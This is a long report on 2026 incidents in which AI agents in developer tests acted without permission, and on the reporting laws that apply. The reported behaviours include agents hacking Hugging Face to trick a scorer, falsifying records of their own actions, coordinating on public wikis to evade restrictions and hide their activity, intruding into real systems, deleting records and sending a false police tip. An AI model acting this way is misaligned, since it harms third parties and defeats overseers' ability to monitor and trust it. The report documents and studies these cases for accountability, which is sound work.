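OpenAI (2026) mentioned none of this in its July 21 announcement and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but the alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had described its July findings as preliminary, so it may not yet have known about every warning. It revealed the activity from May at a security conference on August 5 and gave a fuller list in the technical report.

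On July 28, OpenAI added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not name the services.

#### What outside investigators added

OpenAI invited two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

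Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's explanation of the motive. In July, OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. The researchers found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

Agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. All the examples were small, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called them easy to notice. Even so, a company that searches its logs for misconduct may be reading a record that the model has altered.

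OpenAI set a narrow scope for the investigation. It mostly covered July 7 to 13 and excluded the warnings in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own response. It also excluded a breach of OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets in that breach. The public depends on OpenAI and its hired advisers for information about these excluded subjects. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the findings, although the investigators, who took no payment, wrote that they had disclosed any important removals.

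*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) cites David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, as saying that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access and must weigh how hard to push them.

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report left out the instructions the company had given the agents. Hugging Face's post-mortem was a few pages shorter but contained more direct evidence from its systems.

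### The German wiki

In late August, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, of the research group Nightingale, searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents and found them on DseWiki, an obscure German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

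The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24, according to tbreak. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The wiki's moderator noticed the clutter and began deleting pages in June, and the agents responded by creating backups.

The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they linked the agents to the company through circumstantial evidence. About half the accounts had names suggesting a connection with OpenAI. Server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The activity also stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses associated with OpenAI, which suggested to the researchers that employees had seen the pages and shut the agents down.

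Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki incident for weeks but kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Others said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It acknowledged the incident after the Reuters story but did not say when it had learned of it.

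OpenAI said it considered the incident similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, it also argued that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but would not say when the report had arrived, so officials may have known before the public did.

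#### More sites

Other people soon began looking for the same agents elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave Nightingale's data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and phrases that the OpenAI agents had reused. Others looked for messages about the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa.

In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Everyone they spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than 10 further sites, but their totals varied. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, and Nightingale counted 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008 and link-shortening services run by two universities. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers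 say*, Nolan (2026) reports that agents also collected public crime figures from an FBI website by getting around its limits on automated use.

These totals are less certain than the DseWiki finding. Reuters could not verify every site. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) covers a separate list of at least 14 sites compiled by volunteers. Most of those finds were small, and the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. Searches like these also work only where agents leave something the public can read.

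As of September 10, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. If each website counts as a separate case, OpenAI had acknowledged 1 of the 24 on Nightingale's list, or about 4%. If the whole episode counts as one incident, OpenAI had acknowledged it, but only after Reuters published the story. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him.

The case also exposed errors in an independent database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It created at least two entries for the case on the day of the Reuters story, and both give the wrong year. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024, while the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates their start to May 2023. A researcher who relied on these entries could count one incident from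 2026 as two from earlier years.

### What Anthropic's searches found and missed

Anthropic began looking for similar cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

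Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have understood what had happened. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, a model published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's automatic checks removed the software after about an hour, but nobody appears to have traced it to Anthropic.

Anthropic explained in September that the AI agent it had relied on for the first search had overlooked some relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The overlooked transcripts recorded a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic might have taken longer to find it without the prospect of an outside review.

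Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others at least as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the July search, but it depends on how Anthropic judged severity and on its models checking each other. Anthropic also tested some of its new monitors on the old incidents. Those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the malicious software case, because they too accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

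Anthropic's explanation changed as well:

| Subject | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' alignment | The models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on |
| The model that stopped when it realised its target was real | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, because it usually carried on when researchers reran the test from earlier points |
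| Damage in the Claude Opus 4.7 incident | The model extracted credentials and gained access to a database | The model also deleted records |

Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed, and that its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. Reports published quickly may therefore need to be corrected later.

METR will investigate all four incidents under an agreement that initially lasts eight weeks. It can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Those terms give METR a better chance of finding missed cases than it had at OpenAI.

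### The UK, Meta and Google cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, during a cybersecurity test. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* adds that AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. In 10 of 122 test runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

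AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and turned off some of their safeguards, so the programmer Simon Willison was not surprised that they attacked real targets (Willison). AISI published the incident on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because AISI is independent of the developers, its account is independent evidence about the models, but it is a self-report about the testing, which AISI ran itself.

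In August, Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access and that the model had then broken into another company's systems (Scientific American). Google confirmed a similar case in September. The Indian Express reported that it affected three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

### Visa forms and a false police tip

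Anthropic disclosed more incidents in October, and these did not involve hacking. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

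In July, another model being tested sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay.

The tip had therefore gone unnoticed when Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on September 9. The company claimed only that it had found no other cases as severe as the four intrusions, and the tip doesn't contradict that. But it does show that the September results were not a full list of the times Claude had acted on the outside world.

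### Searching public posts for incidents

All these cases came from tests or training runs. Ordinary users also see AI models misbehave, and some post screenshots. In April 2026, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used such posts to look for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intended. It also included related behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

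1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X, dated from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest out of 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. Only 895 scored 5 or more.
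4. The researchers merged duplicates and removed experiments, leaving 698 incidents.

In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer rejected an agent's proposed change to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which included nothing like this.

To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Claude's agreement with their combined scores was 0.77, which is probably a little too high because the researchers chose Claude for doing best of nine models on these same posts. They had also picked the posts to illustrate particular behaviours, so the test doesn't show what share of the 698 incidents is genuine.

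Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5. A post could score 5 even if its evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or its credibility was in some doubt. People can fake screenshots, though not the shared links. Imperfect merging of duplicates may also have made the total slightly too high or too low.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming can't fully explain the increase. But people may also have been using more agents or posting better evidence.

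The method needs no cooperation from developers. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that conventional collections such as the AI Incident Database under-represent this kind of incident. However, the method would have missed nearly everything in the table above, because users never see a developer's internal tests. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR fills a small part of that gap with 18 incidents from its own evaluations of models that developers had shared with it.

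### Does self-reporting work?

Anthropic's four intrusions are the best evidence for self-reporting. The first victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, and the evidence was in private transcripts, so outsiders would probably never have learned of the intrusions. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then urged other developers to search too. OpenAI published an account of the warnings it had missed, even though California considered the attack on Hugging Face below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

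The other reading is that the public mostly learns what developers detect and choose to publish. The two OpenAI cases support this reading because outsiders had evidence in both. Hugging Face had its security logs, Nightingale had the wiki's edit history, and each told the public about its case before OpenAI did. OpenAI's failure to detect the attack can explain why it didn't disclose it, but its silence about the wiki is harder to excuse if it already knew, as insiders told Reuters.

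Two cases from one company are too few to estimate how often developers stay silent. Outsiders could not run a comparable test of Anthropic because they had no records to compare with its disclosures. Its willingness to publish embarrassing findings is a reason to trust it more, but its first count was wrong. Overall, the second reading fits the evidence better. Self-reports have revealed serious incidents that nobody else could have found, but the number of reported incidents is a poor guide to the number that occurred.

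The table lists more incidents for Anthropic than for any other developer, partly because Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A developer with no incidents in the table may have had none, or may not have searched for them.

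## What must frontier developers report, and what falls outside the rules?

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported the incident to EU regulators and published an account of it. No American law clearly required either step. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the reporting threshold in California's SB 53, and that the New York and Illinois laws due to take effect at the start of 2027 use essentially the same threshold. The EU's reporting duty may be broader, but lawyers disagree about what it covers. The US federal definitions are broader still, but following them is voluntary.

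### California's SB 53

The reporting duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total. These frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident", which can be one of four things:

- Compromised weights: someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
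- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

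A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

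Only the deception test can be met before anyone suffers harm. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and steals $900 million without injuring anyone. The loss is too small to count as catastrophic, and loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. The developer would have to report the theft only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

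If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule may not give early warning, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A model that is out of control and about to hurt someone may not qualify until the injury occurs.

The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

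Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that fail to report.

Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential too. Officials could learn from them about a dangerous weakness before it causes an incident, but only if the developer found it in its assessment.

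*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the idea behind SB 53 is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can check their claims. It also says California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

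### The EU's serious-incident duty

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must report "serious incidents" and the measures they have taken in response to the EU AI Office "without undue delay".

According to Fischer and Presta, the act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches also count, but its guidance isn't binding.

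The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds specific deadlines. In the version published in July 2025, the time allowed for a first report depends on the type of incident:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
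| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

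The first test of these powers concerns the Hugging Face attack and three intrusions by Anthropic's models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and says it is unclear whether the act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission has confirmed only a request for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

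OpenAI has not reported every known incident to the AI Office. In September, independent researchers alleged that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026).

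Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. The Commission reportedly confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that it had not. This may be because OpenAI sent information that did not count as a formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since the only incident it clearly reported was the Hugging Face attack, the most serious of its known incidents.

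OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, then sent an email to a general public inbox. It has since apologised. The paper attributes some of the under-reporting to uncertainty about what the law requires.

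### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, contrasts New York's single deadline with the tiered deadlines used elsewhere. New York's fines are higher for repeat offenders, at up to $3 million for violations after the first.

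The faster deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition. Even if both laws had been in force in July, they would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

### The federal position

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the rules that might apply in particular cases. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident that is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if none of these rules applies.

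In October 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The announcement came soon after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications on a live government website. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

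What "immediately" means could depend partly on whether the time runs from the event or from its detection. Anthropic warned the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip fairly soon after detecting it, but a very long time after the event.

The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The document contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, from limiting what agents can access to notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It defines two kinds of event:

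- A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the operator's limits on the task or its ability to oversee the agent. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
- A near miss did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Suppose a test machine is connected to the internet by mistake. If an agent finds the connection and uses it to enter another company's server, that is a control incident. If staff discover the mistake before the agent uses the connection, it is probably a near miss.

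The definition excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who plants malicious instructions for an agent to read. It also differs from the usual definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The visa applications involved no break-in, but Hoefer thinks they look like a control incident because the model left its practice environment and used a real government service.

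The agencies do not say how serious an action must be to count as "significant". They ask companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and they list shared severity scores as future work. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance and still report different events.

Companies can share information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. Hoefer notes that the guidance also asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause, which could give officials much more information than a brief notification would.

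These voluntary standards could become binding indirectly. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. California would have to decide that the October guidance qualifies. A developer that then chose to comply through the guidance but failed to meet its standards would violate SB 53.

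The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would override parts of state law and introduce federal incident reporting and independent audits, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### The Hugging Face attack under each definition

| Test | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: compromised weights | No | No known death or injury |
| SB 53: catastrophic harm | No | It was a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, but the known harm was far below the threshold |
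| SB 53: loss of control | No | OpenAI arguably lost control of the agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
| SB 53: deception | Arguable | Some agents falsified records, but this may not show a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| EU: serious incident | Disputed | It was a cybersecurity breach, but may not have caused any of the harms listed in the act |
| Federal: control incident | Yes | Agents left their test environment and attacked another company without instructions to do so |
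| Federal: near miss | No | It became an actual incident |

California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Reports on the decision tend to stress that the models were still being tested. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation.

The law's text suggests that the lack of physical or catastrophic harm was the bigger obstacle. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer has released it, and the reporting form must ask about internal use. A model still in training might fall outside the definition if it has not yet passed the computing threshold. But even if the model had been publicly released, the same attack could have failed to meet the three tests that require harm.

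The deception test is the hardest to decide because of the falsified records. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the exception for evaluations designed to provoke deception would not clearly apply. But the known falsifications were minor, and the law also requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge.

Legal commentators disagree about whether the attack meets the EU test. Fischer and Presta think the act's definition arguably excludes it. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. OpenAI's decision to report doesn't settle the question, because a cautious company might report an event even if it had no duty to.

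### Proposed changes to SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. It wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wants stronger protections against models getting around internal security. Monitoring would address a weakness in the current law, whose reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident.

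OpenAI's proposed trigger is narrow, though. It covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, and so would an intrusion in which a model stole passwords. Several other events from 2026 probably would not:

- OpenAI's agents wrote on a German wiki that anyone could edit.
- Anthropic's model filed visa applications through a public form.
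- Another Anthropic model sent the police a false tip.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, criticised Governor Gavin Newsom's choice to veto a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and sign the narrower SB 53 a year later. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face attack depends on how much additional risk the attack demonstrated.

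SB 53 requires yearly recommendations, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. This requirement does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Narrow triggers or near-miss reports

The main argument for a narrow trigger is that a broad one could produce more reports than anyone can use. If Anthropic had to report even one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first scan in its search for intrusions, it would file 9,200 reports from that search alone. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every critical safety incident report developers submit, so adding minor events to that category could delay its response to a dangerous one.

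Reporting also takes staff time, which is one reason the US road-safety regulator reduced its crash-reporting requirements in 2025. The people trying to contain and understand an AI incident would have to do some of this work. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

A broad duty could also make companies less candid because, as Hoefer points out, a detailed report could help someone suing the company. SB 53 keeps reports from the public, but officials can pass them to other state agencies and the federal government. A company might therefore search less thoroughly for problems.

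The case for near-miss reports rests on what they can reveal before serious harm occurs. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) points out that several places already had reporting laws, but the public did not learn about the recent incidents through them. GovAI, a think tank, recommends seven changes:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
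3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbour" arrangements that encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face case supports the first two recommendations. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of the warning signs its staff saw in the six weeks before the attack, such as agents reaching the internet without permission in May. If officials had known, they could have asked why testing was continuing, though they might not have prevented the attack.

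GovAI's safe harbour proposal addresses the worry that companies won't report candidly. If a company reports promptly and completely, a safe harbour could, for example, limit how far a regulator can use the report to punish the company. Deciding how much protection to offer is difficult, because a company shouldn't be able to escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it first.

The argument about noise is weaker if the law names specific events. A rule based on signs of internet access would cover millions of Anthropic's transcripts, but one based on unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems would have covered only the four intrusions Anthropic found. That second rule would still miss OpenAI's early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. The law could also name another event, such as an agent getting past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. This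 would cover the warning in May without requiring a report every time a model behaves oddly.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near misses in its definition of an incident, but notes that experts had not agreed on a standard definition as of July 2025. Governments could start from the federal guidance, although they would have to define "significant" before they could fairly penalise a company for not reporting.

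### Official counts

No government appears to have published how many reports it has received under any of these rules. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and the federal agencies published their guidance only in October 2026. The Commission has confirmed or denied individual reports when journalists asked.

California's first annual summary could provide the first official count. Because it will combine anonymised reports, outsiders may not be able to match its entries to known incidents. It could also accurately report no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though models from four major developers acted on other organisations' systems without permission that year.

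## What do measured undercounts imply for frontier AI reporting?

If California's first annual summary lists no critical safety incidents, its meaning will depend on what share of incidents developers report. Nobody appears to have measured that share for AI laboratories. In studies of hospitals, medicines and workplaces, from about a quarter to more than nine-tenths of cases went unreported.

### Hospitals, medicines and workplaces

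The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) compiled its reference list by reviewing the medical records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Reviewers found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals' own tracking systems had missed 49% of the 266, and that the answers were unclear for another 16%. Hospitals had definitely recorded the other 94 events (35%).

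HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of those 94 events, and that hospitals reported 5 of the 15. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. The reporting rate is rough because it rests on only 15 cases, and the inspector general counted "don't know" responses as unreported.

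HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) used Medicare hospital bills to find 42,236 falls that had put a nursing home resident in hospital with a serious injury. The homes had to record each fall in an assessment they sent to the government, but they left out 18,369 of them.

Reporting of adverse drug reactions (harmful side effects) is much less complete. Regulators rely heavily on doctors and other health workers to notice and report them. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions, then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median undercount was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues' *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions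 by Health Care Professionals* (2023) updated an earlier review that had strongly linked underreporting to health workers' knowledge and attitudes.

Researchers have linked employers' reports of workplace injuries with insurance claims. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of employers each year about injuries and illnesses. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) matched the survey's records for Michigan, person by person, with workers' compensation claims. *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) did the same for six other states. In Sweden, *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries...* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared the official register with an insurer's records.

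| Self-report | Checked against | Undercount |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals' required reports | Reportable events found in medical records that hospitals had also recorded | 67% (10 of 15) |
| US nursing homes' assessments | Hospital bills for serious falls | 43% |
| Drug reaction reports | Reactions found by intensive searches | 94% (median) |
| Employer survey, Michigan | Survey and compensation claims combined | 61% |
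| Employer survey, Michigan | Estimated total | 68% |
| Employer survey, six other states | Estimated total | 24–49% |
| Swedish injury register | Estimated total | About 27% |

The estimated totals come from capture-recapture. In the American studies they are probably too low, because the same person at a company may both complete the survey and file the insurance claims. When Boden and Ozonoff assumed a strong link between the two sources, their estimate of the undercount rose to 29–63%.

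Some of the measured gap may come from how records are matched, though. In *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, written for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Wiatrowski (2014) explains that the survey and workers' compensation follow different rules. An injury from horseplay belongs in the survey but might not qualify for compensation. In some states, an injury a worker suffers while making lunch qualifies for compensation but does not belong in the survey. Some other research concluded that the undercount was small.

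### Detected, judged reportable, filed

An event appears in an organisation's reports only if the organisation detects it, judges it reportable, and files a report. The share of events reported is therefore the share detected, multiplied by the share of detected events judged reportable, multiplied by the share of those for which a report is filed.

Suppose AI developers detect 70% of the events in which a model does something seriously unauthorised, judge 30% of those reportable, and file reports on 80% of the ones they judge reportable. These numbers are hypothetical:

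0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.168

Developers report about one event in six. Out of 1,000 events, they never detect 300, decide that 490 don't need a report, and fail to file a report on another 42.

Different reforms change different steps:

| Hypothetical change | Detected | Judged reportable | Filed | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 17% |
| Higher penalty | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 21% |
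| Better monitoring | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 23% |
| Broader definition | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 34% |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 57% |

A higher penalty mainly affects filing, so here it could add at most 42 reports per 1,000 events. It might also lead companies to report borderline cases. But if it made them afraid to look for problems, and detection fell from 70% to 50%, the share of events reported would drop to 15% even with perfect filing.

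Hospitals recorded 94 of 266 harm events. The rules required them to report 15 of those 94, and they reported 5, or 2% of all harm events. Most of the underreporting was lawful because the rules covered so few events. Hospitals voluntarily reported only 7 of the 79 recorded events that the rules did not cover, which suggests that a broader definition of reportable events would increase reporting.

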